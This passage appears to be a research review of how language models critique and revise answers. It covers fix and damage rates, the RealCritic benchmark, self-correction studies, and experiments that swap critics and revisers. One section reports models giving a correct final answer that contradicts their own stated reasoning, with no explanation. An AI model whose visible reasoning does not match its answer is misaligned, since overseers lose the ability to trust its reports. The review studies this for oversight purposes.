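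A critic can judge every answer correctly and still get the same score as one that approves everything. This happens on free-form problems if the critic cannot solve any problem that the original model got wrong, because its *f* and *d* are then both 0. On four-option questions, the same critic could reject each wrong answer and guess among the other three options. That would give it a fix rate of 33.3%, and a gain of almost 17 points if half of the original answers were right. Its judgement would be extremely valuable for oversight in either case.

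Guessing is a useful baseline for real models too. Tao and colleagues told models when their answers were wrong, so the models didn't have to detect the errors themselves. Some models then found the right answer more often than random guessing would, and others less often. On questions with few options, part of a fix rate may therefore be luck.

### The same rates at different starting points

The table uses self-correction results from Zhang and from Yang and colleagues to show how strongly starting accuracy affects the result in real models. Its last column gives the change in accuracy that the formula predicts if the two rates had stayed the same but half of the answers had been right at the start.

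| Model and test set | Source | Right at start | Fix rate | Damage rate | Actual change (points) | Change at *p* = 0.5 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | Zhang | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | +25.5 | +8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | Zhang | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | −1.1 | +15 |
| Llama3-8B, GSM8K | Yang and colleagues | 71.0% | 44.9% | 8.3% | +7.1 | +18 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, GSM8K | Yang and colleagues | 93.6% | 23.9% | 3.2% | −1.5 | +10 |

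Zhang's two models had the same fix rate. Llama-3.1-70B did far less damage, but it lost accuracy while the smaller model gained 25.5 points. The smaller model started at 17.4%, which is suspiciously low given that its predecessor reached 71.0% on the same test set in the other study. Zhang also shows that details such as answer extraction and output length limits can alter the results. Many of the smaller model's "fixes" may therefore be cases where it only produced a usable answer on its second try, though this wouldn't change the arithmetic.

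The last column is hypothetical because the rates may change with the answers. Reitich treats them as specific to a procedure and a set of tasks, and in his arithmetic experiments they differed between easier and harder problems. RealCritic's supplied answers also differ from a critic's own in ways other than accuracy. The formula can show that part of a gap between self-critique and cross-critique would arise even if the rates stayed the same, but finding out how much requires measuring both rates in each mode.

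Total scores before and after correction are not enough for that. Reitich cites a 2024 study by Huang and colleagues, in which GPT-4 went from 191 right answers out of 200 to 183 after reviewing its own work. It could have fixed none of its 9 errors and made 8 right answers wrong, or fixed all 9 and made 17 wrong, so the fix rate could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

Tang and colleagues report how many answers went from wrong to right as a share of all items, which is (1 − *p*)*f* rather than *f*. On ARC, o1-mini fixed 68 of the 84 wrong answers, a fix rate of 81%, but the fixed answers made up only 26% of all items. It damaged 17 of the 179 right answers, a damage rate of 9.5%, and these made up 6% of all items. A reader who mistook the published shares for fix rates would badly underestimate how often the critic corrected wrong answers.

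Yang and colleagues tried to correct for the starting accuracy with a single number, the Relative Self-Correction Score. It places the final accuracy on a scale from *p*² to 2*p* − *p*², so that 0.5 means no change. But the score still depends on the starting accuracy. The critic with *f* = 0.4 and *d* = 0.1 would score 0.80 when half of the initial answers are right and 0.22 when 90% are. Reporting the two rates separately is clearer.

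*A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) shows that if these two rates stay constant over repeated rounds, accuracy approaches *f*/(*f* + *d*), wherever it starts. For the example critic, this limit is 0.4/0.5, or 80%, which is also its break-even point. From a start of 50%, accuracy would rise to 65%, then 72.5%, then about 76%. From a start of 90%, it would fall to 85%, then 82.5%, then about 81%.

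Yang and colleagues tested this prediction over five rounds with models from 2023 and 2024. It closely matched the measured accuracy on most kinds of task they tried. They showed the model only its latest answer and asked the question again, whereas RealCritic keeps the earlier critiques and corrections in view. This may make a model less likely to change its previous conclusions, or it may help the model detect a repeated mistake. Either effect would change the rates from one round to the next, so the limit calculated from the first round may not hold.

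## Benchmark results for self-critique, cross-critique and iterative critique

Tang and colleagues published RealCritic's first scores in January 2025, for six models from 2024. Five were models they called classical, which do not reason at length before answering, and the sixth was OpenAI's o1-mini. The table shows the percentage of correct final answers, averaged over the eight test sets. Some differences are off by 0.1 because of rounding.

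| Model | Solving alone | Self-critique | Change from solving alone | Cross-critique | Change from solving alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-70B | 56.0 | 51.7 | −4.3 | 55.8 | −0.2 |
| Mistral Large | 58.9 | 57.1 | −1.8 | 61.0 | +2.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Math | 67.6 | 62.5 | −5.1 | 58.7 | −8.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 64.0 | 61.0 | −2.9 | 57.2 | −6.8 |
| GPT-4o | 58.6 | 54.1 | −4.6 | 55.1 | −3.5 |
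| o1-mini | 59.3 | 62.6 | +3.3 | 65.6 | +6.3 |

Self-critique made the five classical models worse and o1-mini better. In cross-critique, all six models scored above the 50% that a critic would get by approving everything, and o1-mini scored highest. Tang and colleagues concluded that classical models are much worse critics than o1-mini, even though they solve problems about as well. The results for individual test sets make this conclusion less certain.

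### What happened in self-critique

About 80% of the five classical models' combined loss from self-critique came from GPQA and MMLU-STEM, two sets of multiple-choice science questions. Self-critique made little difference on the five maths sets, where average changes ranged from −2.6 points (LLaMA) to +0.5 (Mistral).

The largest loss from self-critique was on MMLU-STEM, where Qwen2.5-72B-Math's accuracy fell from 86.3% to 50.7% after it reviewed its answers, so it must have spoiled at least 41% of its right answers. Tang and colleagues suggest that self-critique is harder in fields that require deep expertise, but that doesn't explain this loss, because the model had already answered those questions correctly. The prompt may be partly responsible, since it describes every question as a maths problem, and a model might then have written out a value when the checker expected the letter of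 an option. This is only a guess, and the results on ARC count against it, because ARC is also multiple-choice and no classical model lost more than 3 points there.

o1-mini's average gain depends heavily on two other sets, ARC and College Math. It scored 68.1% on ARC when solving alone, while the other models scored between 86.7% and 94.3%. On College Math it scored 20.1%, and the others scored between 40.1% and 46.2%. After self-critique it reached 87.5% and 44.1%, roughly where the other models had started. Without these two sets its average change is −2.9 points.

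o1-mini had the highest score of the six on the much harder OlympiadBench, so it would be strange for it to be so much worse than the others at these problems. The checker may have failed to parse some of its first answers. The critique prompt prescribes a detailed template, so the second answers may have been easier to parse, and some apparent corrections may only have been changes of format. Tang and colleagues don't report how many answers the checker could not parse, so this is also conjecture.

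On College Math, o1-mini's self-critique corrected 68 of 223 wrong answers and spoiled one of 56 right answers. On ARC, where 179 of its first answers were right and 84 were wrong, self-critique corrected 81% of the wrong answers and spoiled 9.5% of the right ones. The solutions supplied for cross-critique were split almost evenly between right and wrong on every set, with 131 right and 132 wrong on ARC.

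Removing o1-mini's two best sets and keeping its two worst would be unfair, though. It lost 23.1 points on GPQA and 28.0 on MMLU-STEM, where the other models also did badly. If only those two sets are removed, its average gain is 12.9 points. The best evidence that o1-mini could improve its answers comes from MATH and OlympiadBench, where its first scores were not suspiciously low. It gained 10.1 points on MATH and 6.4 on OlympiadBench, while no classical model gained more than 1.5 on either. Tang and colleagues did not test direct revision, so the critiques may not account for all of these gains.

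### What happened in cross-critique

Four of the six models scored lower in cross-critique than when they solved the same problems alone, though LLaMA scored only slightly lower. Qwen2.5-72B-Math would have scored about 9 points higher if it had ignored the supplied solutions and solved each problem itself. Its 8.7-point advantage over the 50% baseline is therefore poor evidence that it was good at critiquing.

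The supplied solutions helped on hard problems, where they were right more often than the critics' own answers. GPT-4o scored 36.3% on OlympiadBench by itself and 45.3% in cross-critique. On GSM8K, being given another model's solution reduced its score from 94.9% to 84.6%. In 28 of the 40 results for classical models, the cross-critique score falls between the model's own accuracy and 50%. One would expect this if a critic sometimes accepts the supplied answer and sometimes replaces it with its own.

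Nearly all the improvement over the baseline came from ARC, GSM8K and MATH. On the other five sets, every classical model scored below 50% on average, and GPT-4o was 8.8 points below. All five models would have scored higher on these sets by approving every answer. o1-mini was 2.2 points above the baseline on these sets, but it also scored below 50% on GPQA.

The main reason is that the critics often turned right answers into wrong ones. Tang and colleagues report that this happened in 15% to 30% of all cases on GPQA and MMLU-STEM. Only half the supplied answers were right to begin with, so the critics damaged about 30% to 60% of the right answers. Someone relying on these critics to review scientific work would have faced many false alarms.

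Tang and colleagues also tested three models on a separate set in which every solution was wrong, so the score is the fix rate. LLaMA corrected 41.5% of the solutions, Qwen2.5-72B 39.7% and Qwen2.5-72B-Math 37.5%. Fix rates reached 85% on GSM8K but were below 20% on OlympiadBench and Minerva Math. The order of the models is surprising, because LLaMA was the weakest of the three at solving problems and Qwen2.5-72B-Math was the strongest. The set may have been particularly hard for the Qwen models, because some of the wrong solutions probably came from Qwen2.5-72B.

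LLaMA may also have been more likely to change answers, right or wrong. If each model's fix rate was the same in the main cross-critique test, the scores there imply damage rates of about 30% for LLaMA, 25% for Qwen2.5-72B and 20% for Qwen2.5-72B-Math. LLaMA, which corrected the most wrong answers, would then also have spoiled the most right ones.

The published shares also make models look much better at correcting other models' errors than their own. In cross-critique, the models turned wrong answers into right ones in 30% to 45% of all cases on ARC and GSM8K, while in self-critique the figure was typically below 5%. But 93% to 97% of the classical models' own first answers on GSM8K were right, so self-critique could correct at most 7%.

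### More than one round

In the iterative mode, Tang and colleagues found that LLaMA, Mistral Large and Qwen2.5-72B-Math declined steadily across rounds, while Qwen2.5-72B stayed about level. GPT-4o improved at first in cross-critique but declined in self-critique. o1-mini kept its gains and did best in the early rounds.

Some of the decline may be due to the prompt for the later rounds, which asks "Are you sure your critic is correct?" and so implies that the previous critique was wrong. Zhang's comparison of prompts showed that pressure to change answers can do more harm than good. A model that changes its answers when repeatedly questioned will eventually abandon some right ones.

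Repeated critique may work better when a model starts with several attempts. In *Refining Over Resampling* (Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues, 2026), small open-weight models solved each maths problem eight times. Each attempt went through four rounds in which the model rewrote its solution, critiqued the new version and corrected it. A majority vote then decided the final answer. On MATH problems, Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 58.0% with this method, compared with 29.4% for a vote among eight ordinary attempts.

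The critiques accounted for little of that improvement. When Bilal and colleagues removed the critique but let the model keep rewriting and correcting its solutions, it still scored 55.6%, so the critique contributed 2.4 of the 26.2 points gained. For the stronger Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the vote alone gave 79.0%, rewriting and correcting raised this to 80.4%, and the critique raised it to 81.6%. Across the two models and five test sets, adding a critique helped in nine of ten comparisons and made no difference in the other. The benefit looks fairly consistent, but it is small and required extra computation. Four full rounds add 12 model calls to each attempt, compared with eight without the critique.

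More rounds did not steadily improve the results. With eight attempts per problem, Ministral-8B scored 45.0% on AMC competition problems after two rounds, then 35.0%, 42.5% and 40.0% after three, four and five. A single problem appears to be worth 2.5 points on this test, so much of the variation could be due to chance.

### Earlier results on self-correction

The classical models' results agree with an older finding about *intrinsic self-correction*, in which a model revises its answer without any outside information. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that some early studies reporting large gains from self-correction had used the answer key to decide when to stop, so the model never had the chance to change a correct answer to a wrong one.

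With the answer key, GPT-3.5 improved from 75.9% to 84.3% on GSM8K and from 75.8% to 89.7% on CommonSenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions. Without it, one round of self-correction reduced the scores to 75.1% and 38.1%. GPT-4 lost 4 points on GSM8K after one round and another 2.5 after a second. Other prompts reduced some of the losses, but none produced a gain.

Huang and colleagues attribute the collapse on CommonSenseQA to wrong options that seem relevant to the question. Merely asking the model to review its answer can then push it towards one of them. The same problem may have affected MMLU-STEM and GPQA in RealCritic, though again it would not explain why ARC was almost unaffected.

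Some other gains disappeared when Huang and colleagues made fairer comparisons. In *multi-agent debate*, several copies of a model criticise one another's answers before settling on one. With nine responses per question, debate reached 83.0% on GSM8K, but a simple majority vote among nine independent answers reached 88.2%. An earlier study had reported that self-correction raised the score on a constrained writing task from 44.0% to 67.0%, but its feedback prompt explained the task more fully than its original prompt. When Huang and colleagues put the fuller instructions in the original prompt, the first attempt scored 81.8%, and self-correction lowered this to 75.1%.

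Two other early results suggest that the main difficulty was finding errors. According to Tang and colleagues, Tyen and colleagues (2023) found that models struggled to detect reasoning errors but could correct them when told where the errors were. Stechly and colleagues (2024) found that checks by an independent verifier could significantly improve accuracy. *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) found a similar dependence on outside information in training, where a model's own verdicts helped, but usually less than true labels did.

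Small models can still struggle to fix a wrong solution when they are given the correct answer. In *More Yap Less Meaning*, Igitkhanian and Arakelyan (2026) gave models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters their own wrong solutions together with the correct answers. Each model wrote a hint meant to help without revealing the answer, then tried the problem again with the hint. Average accuracy rose by only 4.4 points, even though the method left solutions that were already right unchanged.

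Many of the hints were too general or contained faulty logic. Longer hints tended to help less, often because they were full of repetition or irrelevant text. The reasoning models gained no more than the others, although the limit of 2,048 tokens (word fragments) may have cut their reasoning short. The models did not have to detect their errors, but they still often failed to explain them helpfully. The study covers only small models, so larger ones may be much better at explaining their mistakes.

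### When reconsidering an answer helps

Results with newer models depend strongly on the task. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* tested five models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on logic problems, difficult reasoning questions and word games. Self-correction improved the models' combined results on every benchmark.

The largest gains were on SAT, a benchmark in which the model must find true-or-false values for the variables in a logical formula that make the formula true. Such values can be very hard to find but are easy to check. Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) contains expert-level questions, and the study used only the multiple-choice ones. The study reports changed answers as shares of all items, and the table converts these shares to fix and damage rates.

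| Model | SAT, before and after | SAT fix rate | SAT damage rate | HLE, before and after | HLE fix rate | HLE damage rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2512 | 34.6% to 65.0% | 50% | 6% | 9.5% to 12.5% | 10% | 63% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 75.6% to 93.6% | 74% | 0% | 11.0% to 13.5% | 12% | 77% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.6% to 92.7% | 68% | under 1% | 13.5% to 20.0% | 17% | 63% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 60.7% to 82.9% | 58% | under 1% | 16.5% to 23.5% | 19% | 52% |
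| Gemini Pro (3 on SAT, 2.5 on HLE) | 97.0% to 100% | 100% | 0% | 34.2% to 35.4% | 16% | 27% |

On SAT, the models corrected at least half of their errors and lost almost none of their right answers. On HLE, four of the five models lost more than half of their right answers but still improved, because they had few to lose. If Claude Haiku 4.5 had ignored its first answers and tried again with the same 11% accuracy, its fix rate would have been 11% and its damage rate 89%. Its actual rates were not much better, so its small gain on HLE is weak evidence of an ability to recognise its own errors.

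On SAT, the model reconsidered its answer and produced a new one in a single step, without writing a critique, so its strong results measure direct revision. Only the harder reasoning tests, including HLE, used a separate critique. The SAT results still show that models can benefit from reconsidering an answer when they have a reliable way to check it.

Results on BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH), a set of difficult reasoning questions, support this explanation. Two recent models rated how easy each type of question was to check, and the models under test tended to gain more on the types rated easier (a rank correlation of 0.65, where 1 would mean identical rankings). Many tasks that people want help overseeing would probably be rated hard to check.

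When there is no clear way to test an answer, a model asked to reconsider it may simply replace it. In Codenames, a game in which players give one-word clues to groups of words, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its first clue in about 99% of turns and its score fell, while the other four models improved.

Results varied even more in Zhang's survey of open-weight models. Revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K and 9 of 26 on Corr2Cause, a test of causal reasoning. But it raised Qwen3-Coder-30B's accuracy on Corr2Cause from 56.1% to 83.7%.

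Zhang also tried to predict from the first answer whether revision would help. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, revising every answer lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while revising only the answers the method selected raised it to 86.0%. On the Qwen3-Coder model's Corr2Cause answers, the method left accuracy at 56.1% and missed the entire gain from revision. Zhang treats these results as exploratory because the records don't always show that the evaluation was independent of the data used to tune the method.

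Several reasoning models in the survey spoiled few of their right answers when revising. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B corrected 48.1% of its errors on GSM8K and spoiled 4.2% of its right answers. The related 7B model corrected 40.1% of its errors on Corr2Cause and spoiled 3.3% of its right answers. These results are in line with o1-mini's gains in maths, but a second pass may help a reasoning model just by giving it more time. Phi-4-reasoning-plus reached its reasoning limit on 650 of its 1,319 first attempts at the GSM8K questions and on 546 of the revisions. It corrected 27 answers and spoiled 31, and these changes could reflect either better judgement or the chance to finish an incomplete calculation.

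### Does it matter whose error it is?

A model may fail to correct its own error because it cannot recognise the error or because it does not stop to check. To separate these possibilities, *Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) gave models the same error once in the user's message, to which they replied, and once at the start of their own response, which they then continued.

In the simplest example, the question is what 1 + 1 equals and the answer given is 3. The model corrected this answer when it came from the user, but stopped without correcting it when it was already part of the model's own response.

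Let P(own) be the share of problems that the model gets right when the error is in its own response, and P(user) the share it gets right when the error is in the user's message. The *blind spot* is then

blind spot = 1 − P(own) / P(user)

A blind spot of 0 means the location of the error makes no difference, and 1 means the model never recovers from errors in its own response. A model that recovered from 80% of errors in user messages and 20% of errors in its own responses would have a blind spot of 0.75.

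Tsui tested 14 open non-reasoning models on errors in simple questions and multi-step maths. Their average blind spot was 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3%, which is strong evidence that the models could often have corrected these errors. Claude Sonnet 4, one of the few closed models that allowed this kind of test, had a blind spot of 41.4%.

Training data may explain part of the difference. Tsui counted words that often introduce a correction, such as "wait" and "however", in the examples developers use to train models. The typical example had none in most datasets for ordinary models, but 30 and 170 in two large datasets for reasoning models. Fine-tuning on 5,306 examples of error correction reduced the blind spot by 76.0%.

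However, the experiment does not show that models are biased in favour of their own work. In one version the model starts a new reply, and in the other it is partway through a response, where it would naturally continue. Tsui acknowledges that the design cannot separate the effects of authorship and position, so limits the claim to the *conversational role* of the text.

The difference was also much smaller for mistakes that models had made themselves. When Tsui took errors that models had left uncorrected in their own answers and presented them as the user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Some of the errors they missed may have been beyond their ability, but the experiment doesn't show how many.

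The blind spot is therefore unlikely to explain much of the self-critique loss in RealCritic. RealCritic presents a model's own solution in a new message and describes it as a student's, which is close to the version in which Tsui's models did well. The classical models still failed to improve, perhaps because they found their own errors harder to recognise than errors a researcher had inserted.

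### Error detection inside a chain of reasoning

Tests of finished answers may miss some of a reasoning model's ability to critique. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) studied this in Qwen3-4B and three models of 8 to 32 billion parameters from the DeepSeek-R1 family. They inserted an arithmetic error, such as 3 + 4 = 6, into the models' reasoning on maths problems, let the models continue, and checked both the conclusion of the reasoning and the final answer.

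The final answer was often right even when the reasoning had gone wrong. In one case, the inserted error led the model to conclude in its reasoning that the answer was $20, but it then gave the correct answer of $18 without mentioning a mistake. The DeepSeek models recovered silently on 55% to 78% of the GSM8K problems and explicitly corrected the error on fewer than 6%. Qwen3-4B made explicit corrections more often, on 42.7% of the GSM8K problems and 81.9% of the MATH problems.

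The models might have remembered the answers or solved the problems again from scratch. Phan and colleagues repeated the test with new, unpublished problems, and the silent recoveries continued. They also continued when the researchers hid the question during the final answer, or required that answer to begin by referring to the reasoning above. Memory is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the models may still have solved the problems again. Reasoning often restates the facts of a problem, so a model may be able to solve it without seeing the question.

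The models rarely recovered silently from their own mistakes. Silent recovery occurred in at most 1.9% of all cases, but most of the original reasoning was right and needed no recovery. Among cases where the reasoning reached a wrong conclusion, the rate ranged from 0% to about 11%, depending on the model and test set. This is close to the range Tsui found for models' own errors, although the two experiments measured different things. In both, models handled inserted errors much better than their own, so a critic's score on inserted errors may greatly overstate how well it can correct its own errors.

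Phan and colleagues also looked for signs of error detection in the models' internal activity. They took the average activity during silent recoveries and subtracted the average activity during runs in which both the reasoning and the answer were right. They called the difference the *critique vector* and added it to, or subtracted it from, a model's activity while the model worked.

On ProcessBench, adding the vector raised the share of flawed solutions in which the models found the first error by about 5 percentage points, and subtracting it lowered that share. On GSM8K problems with inserted errors, Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose from 77% to nearly 90% with the vector added and fell to just above 50% with it subtracted. The vector therefore affects a process that matters for finding and correcting errors. Adding it may also make a model more likely to judge any solution flawed, since Qwen3-4B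 became somewhat worse at accepting sound solutions.

The effects on ordinary problems were much smaller and less consistent. Adding the vector raised the 32B model's score on MATH from 94.3% to 95.0%, but lowered the 14B model's score on GSM8K from 71.3% to 70.3%. Qwen3-4B gained about 5 points on GSM8K, from 57.7%. The same model had scored about 96% on GSM8K earlier in the study, so this gain may partly reflect a problem with the later test.

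Silent correction improves the model's answer but is of limited use to an overseer. Anyone reading the reasoning in the $18 example would see a calculation that ends at $20, followed by a different answer and no explanation.

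## Experiments that swap the critic or the reviser

A closed-loop score depends on both the critic and the reviser, so it does not show which one caused a good or bad result. In RealCritic, one model does both jobs. Researchers can learn more by giving the jobs to different models and changing one model at a time.

### Separating the two contributions

Suppose a reviser can correct a share *b* of wrong answers without a critique. A critic correctly explains the error in a share *q* of wrong answers, and such a critique rescues a share *u* of the answers that the reviser could not have corrected alone. If poor critiques neither help nor harm, then

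fix rate = *b* + (1 − *b*) × *q* × *u*

With *b* = 0.2, *q* = 0.5 and *u* = 0.5, the fix rate is 40%. A reviser with *b* = 0.4 that ignores every critique has the same fix rate. Several controls help separate these quantities.

| Control | What the researchers change | What they learn |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed reviser | The critic | Whether one critic helps this reviser more than another does |
| Fixed critique | The reviser | How much the result depends on who acts on the critique |
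| Direct revision | They remove the critique | How often the reviser succeeds alone (*b*) |
| Placebo critique | They supply generic advice or a critique of some other answer | Whether the content of the critique matters |
| Equal compute | They spend the cost of the critique on more attempts | Whether the critique is worth its cost |

Comparisons between critics also need the same original answers, because critics catch fewer errors in the work of stronger models.

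### Critiques compared with extra attempts

Saunders and colleagues used two of these controls in 2022. Their models summarised one aspect of a text, such as a story's setting, then revised the summary with or without a critique. Each model wrote its own summary, critique and revision, and kept the revision only if it rated it less likely than the original summary to contain a flaw.

Revising with a critique and revising directly, without one, both improved the larger models' summaries. Critiques gave an advantage over direct revision only when the model wrote several and used the one it rated most helpful. That selection takes extra computation, so to give direct revision a similar advantage, the researchers had the model revise the same summary eight times without a critique and choose the version it thought least likely to be flawed. This appeared to work better than revising with a selected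 critique, although the results were noisy.

The winning method still relied on the model's ability to evaluate summaries, since the model had to choose among eight, but the model never had to explain a flaw. Small models did not benefit from either kind of revision, and did especially badly with critiques when they had to accept every revision. Because each model was both critic and reviser, the larger models' success could reflect better critiques, better revising or both.

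Repair is easier to compare with fresh attempts in programming, because tests can show whether a program works. Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023), in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, compared writing and repairing programs with writing the same total number of fresh ones. When GPT-4 wrote ten programs and repaired each one once, its success rate was 1.05 times that of 20 fresh programs. When it wrote two and tried ten repairs of each, its success rate was 0.97 times that of 22 fresh programs. Repair worked better when the model started with more programs.

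Seeing a failed attempt can make small models less likely to succeed when they retry. Verma (2026), in *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, gave models up to eight retries on each of 378 programming tasks. Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B solved 56.6% of the tasks at its first attempt, 74.9% after retries that only repeated the original request, and 68.8% after retries in which it saw its failed program and the test results. It also solved 68.8% when it saw the failed program with only a notice that it was incorrect, so the test results added no measurable benefit.

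Seeing the failed program seems to have anchored the models to it. Across three sizes, 33% to 68% of retries were nearly identical to the previous program when the model could see it, compared with 2% to 14% when it could not. The disadvantage shrank as first attempts improved, and at 7 billion parameters the methods were statistically tied. Repeated guessing also has an unusual advantage here because the tests identify the first program that works, whereas an overseer without such tests would have to choose among the attempts.

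### Changing the size of one model

*Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines* divides the work among a generator (which writes the first answer), a critic and a reviser. The researchers varied the size of one model and kept the other two at the largest size. They used six sizes of Qwen3, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and four sizes of Gemma 3, from 1 to 27 billion.

The five tasks were planning a day of meetings, summarising news articles, solving logic puzzles, making programs faster and supplying a missing sentence in a story. The table shows the difference between the best and worst results as each model's size varied. The figures are percentage points, except for the story task, which GPT-4 graded on its own scale.

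| Task | Family | Varying the generator | Varying the critic | Varying the reviser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting planning | Qwen3 | 16.0 | 9.0 | 32.0 |
| | Gemma 3 | 24.0 | 8.0 | 34.0 |
| News summaries | Qwen3 | 10.0 | 8.0 | 23.4 |
| | Gemma 3 | 25.1 | 6.3 | 16.8 |
| Logic puzzles | Qwen3 | 8.7 | 3.9 | 13.4 |
| | Gemma 3 | 27.6 | 5.8 | 17.5 |
| Faster programs | Qwen3 | 28.0 | 4.0 | 50.0 |
| | Gemma 3 | 37.5 | 5.0 | 17.0 |
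| Story sentences | Qwen3 | 2.8 | 0.6 | 5.6 |
| | Gemma 3 | 2.5 | 0.6 | 4.4 |

The critic's size mattered least in all ten comparisons. The reviser's size mattered most for Qwen3. For Gemma 3, the generator's size mattered more than the reviser's on three of the five tasks.

On every task except news summaries, adding the smallest critic, the 0.6B Qwen3 model, improved results by more than the difference between the best and worst critic sizes. Compared with direct revision, its critiques raised average results by 4.6 to 11.1 percentage points on the first four tasks and added 3.7 to 4.0 points on GPT-4's scale on the story task.

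The researchers graded critiques by hand to find out why a larger critic added so little. They scored each critique from 1 (fundamentally wrong) to 5 (complete and correct), where 3 or more meant that it would not mislead the reviser. On the logic puzzles, 70% of the 32B critic's critiques and 64% of the 0.6B critic's scored at least 3. When the larger critic was right, the smaller one usually gave usable feedback too, but the smaller one found fewer of the errors.

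In one example, a plan gave Ronald 60 minutes when he needed 75, and started Nancy's meeting before she was available. The small critic identified only the error in Ronald's meeting, while the large critic identified both. A plan scored zero if it broke any constraint, so a reviser working from the small critic's critique would have had to find the error in Nancy's meeting itself.

The researchers offer two explanations for the flat results: the critiques differed little in quality, and revisers did not always use the extra information in the better ones. The design may also have favoured small critics, because the reviser in the main comparison was always the 32B model, which could have made up for an incomplete critique. The researchers saw similar patterns with 14B and 8B models in the fixed roles, but they did not test every combination of critic and reviser. They also limited the planning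 and logic tasks to easier cases because even their largest model did poorly on the hardest ones.

The prompt may have held back the larger critics on the programming task. Its printed example shows a slow program and an improved version and asks for a critique of the improved version, but the example critique is about a flaw in a line that appears only in the slow program. A critic of any size that copied this example would have learned to criticise the wrong code. The models also had to keep each output within 700 tokens, which left little room for long reasoning.

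### How a reviser can hide or create failures

Much of the reviser's apparent importance came from small revisers making answers worse. With the generator and critic fixed at 32B, 12 of the 30 combinations of task and reviser size gave worse results than the original answers.

The researchers examined 50 of these failures in detail. In each, the 0.6B reviser had made the answer worse, while the 32B reviser had done better with the same answer and critique. In 41 of them, the critique was not misleading, but the small reviser had changed correct parts of the answer while trying to follow the critique. A closed-loop score would count these failures against the critic.

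In the other nine cases the critique was misleading. The small reviser followed the bad advice, but the large reviser ignored it. A closed-loop test with the large reviser would not have detected the critic's mistakes, because they did no damage to the revisions. The same critiques might still have misled an overseer who relied on them.

Critiques can affect revisions a great deal when they differ more in quality. Olausson and colleagues kept the reviser fixed and replaced its own feedback with feedback from a stronger model. Code Llama did better with feedback from GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, and GPT-3.5 did better with feedback from GPT-4. In each case, the weaker model also did better with this feedback than with the same number of fresh attempts.

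They then recruited 16 people to explain what was wrong with 40 failed GPT-4 programs. GPT-4 was always the reviser and tried to repair each program with its own feedback and with the human feedback.

| Difficulty of the problem | Successful repairs with GPT-4's feedback | Successful repairs with human feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 42.6% | 62.2% |
| Interview | 19.3% | 45.7% |
| Competition | 3.7% | 14.7% |
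| All | 33.3% | 52.6% |

GPT-4's feedback was inaccurate in 32 of 80 cases, compared with 7 of 80 for the human feedback. The people expressed uncertainty in seven cases, which GPT-4 never did. Only two of the human explanations contained blocks of code, so GPT-4 was rarely just copying a solution from them.

This accuracy gap is much wider than the one between the 0.6B and 32B critics on logic puzzles, so the results are compatible. A larger critic may help little if its critiques hardly improve, but much more accurate critiques can help even a strong reviser. The large benefit from human-checked feedback in *CriticEval* fits this explanation.

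### When a better critique is harder to use

*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (Kim, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026) swapped critics and revisers on 1,000 writing tasks. The tasks had no answer key, so the study used model judges. One judge rated the critiques without seeing the revisions, another rated how closely each revision followed its critique, and a third measured how much the writing improved.

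The table shows the comparisons in which the critic and the reviser grew by the same amount, starting from the same model. All changes are on a ten-point scale.

| Change | Rating of the critique | How closely the revision followed it | Improvement in the writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 critic from 8B to 32B | +0.13 | −0.22 | +0.09 |
| Qwen3 reviser from 8B to 32B | Same critique | +1.00 | +0.31 |
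| Llama critic from 8B to 70B | +0.33 | +0.01 | +0.15 |
| Llama reviser from 8B to 70B | Same critique | +1.09 | +0.32 |

Larger critics received higher ratings in all five comparisons of critics, but the writing improved by only 0.02 to 0.15 more with them than with smaller critics, so they may have helped slightly. In the four comparisons of revisers, the extra improvement ranged from 0.31 to 0.56.

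The reviser comparison lacks an important control, because Kim and colleagues did not measure whether a 32B model would improve an 8B model's draft just as much without the critique. The larger revisers followed the critiques more closely, but some of their extra improvement may still reflect better writing ability.

A story about calligraphy and martial arts shows how a better-rated critique can be less useful. The 8B critic recommended a few separate changes, including a former rival and a stronger ending, and the 8B reviser made most of them. The 32B critic recommended a redesign in which the symbolism, the rival's story, the climax and the ending all fitted together. The reviser followed only isolated parts of this advice and left the rival unconnected to the climax. The judge rated the 32B critic's feedback at 9.00 and the 8B critic's at 8.33, but rated how well the reviser followed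 the feedback at 3.50 for the 32B critic and 8.75 for the 8B critic.

Kim and colleagues call this a *reachability gap*, meaning that the advice requires more than the reviser can do. They chose this example and three others because all four showed the pattern, so the examples do not establish how often it occurs. A skilled human editor might well prefer the 32B critic's advice, but a closed-loop test with the 8B reviser could penalise the critic for giving it.

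### Training a critic for a particular reviser

To reward critiques that a reviser can use, Kim and colleagues created TAIScore, short for Targeted Actionable Improvement Score. A model judge reads the task, the original answer, the critique and the revision, and gives four ratings:

- whether the critique is valid, specific and important
- whether the reviser followed it
- whether the revision improved the aspect that the critique addressed
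- whether the critique and the revision stayed faithful to the task

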